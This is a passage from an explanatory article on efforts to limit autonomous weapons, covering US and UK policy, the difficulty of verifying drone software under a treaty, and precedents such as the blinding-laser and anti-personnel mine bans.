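In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 28 September at the latest, to update the directive. Tan reports that the government hadn't published a new version by late September. She also reports that several provisions of the 2023 version, including the reliance on human judgement, resemble what the American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva.

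The American delegation may have been willing to follow such rules at home but not to make them an international obligation, which would fit its opposition to a treaty in 2021 under another president. Or it may have wanted to keep the UN text from constraining a looser directive. The timing somewhat favours the second explanation, but only the new directive's wording could settle the question.

Companies and other governments are also contesting who sets the limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 30 November, British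 prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain hopes to put this principle into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 in 2027, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### Could anyone check a slowdown?

Arms control treaties have worked best where inspectors could count things. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and takes years to build. An autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software, which a soldier can replace in minutes.

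An army could hide a forbidden program from inspectors, however many drones they examined, by removing it before the visit and putting it back afterwards. If the program stayed in place on 1 percent of the army's drones, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Neither side would let the other read its drone software, because the code would show what the drone can recognize and how it copes with jamming, and the enemy would use that information. The December 2025 draft avoided this problem by leaving checks to each state. Each state, including Russia, would have reviewed any update to its own weapons that significantly changed how they pick targets. States could share their methods voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

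The war provides a rough form of inspection all the same, because each army collects the other's wreckage. What it can prove depends on how the rule is written:

| Rule | What a captured drone could show |
|---|---|
| A person must be able to stop every attack | A drone with no antenna, modem or cable breaks the rule. One with a modem may or may not comply |
| No searching for people | A target list that includes soldiers would be strong evidence, if investigators can decrypt it |
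| A person must approve each target | Very little, because the approval happens at the ground station |
| Slower development | Almost nothing |

The slowdown Zelenskyy asked for is the hardest of these to check, because there is no unit for measuring the pace of research and much of the work happens on ordinary computers. A rule about equipment or target lists would be much more practical.

Ground stations could help enforce the rule on approval by keeping sealed logs of who approved each target and when, for investigators to open after the war. An army could cheat by flying unlogged drones, but it would have to fly many of them to gain much, and many soldiers would then know.

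Fear that others will cheat has so far blocked agreement. States want to accept limits without giving an advantage to a less conscientious enemy, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Ukraine already faces this danger because it is fighting such an enemy.

### How treaty supporters can answer

Their best answer is that the law of war has never depended on inspections. Nobody checks in advance whether a pilot will bomb a hospital, and armies do sometimes bomb them. Yet few people think the ban on attacking hospitals is useless. It affects what officers teach, which orders soldiers may refuse, and what prosecutors can charge people with afterwards.

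In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban has held well without an inspection system. But blinding lasers were never very useful, whereas a drone that can hit its target despite jamming may decide whether soldiers hold a trench. The laser ban therefore doesn't show that a ban on autonomous weapons would work without inspectors.

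Supporters of a new law can also negotiate it outside the CCW. Over 100 states have been pushing for one, by The Guardian's count, and Løvold concludes that they will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) both began outside the CCW, without Russia or the United States. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from making and selling them, leaving fewer suppliers and making it harder for other groups to buy them. It could also address who is responsible for a drone with no link to an operator. Current proposals leave that question open, according to León Castellanos-Jankiewicz in the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026).

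A treaty limiting self-targeting drones would do little to restrain Russia, and Ukraine might not comply if Russia didn't. In June 2025 Zelenskyy signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. His government argued that it couldn't give up a weapon the invader was using every day, and it could make the same argument about self-targeting drones.

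The ICRC's version would restrict Ukraine less than the mine treaty did, though. It would let Ukraine keep its interceptors, its guided FPV drones and even drones that search for tanks by themselves. Ukrainian pilots could still attack soldiers and cars after looking at them. Ukraine would lose the ability to send drones after people where no control link works, but it has never publicly said that it needs this.
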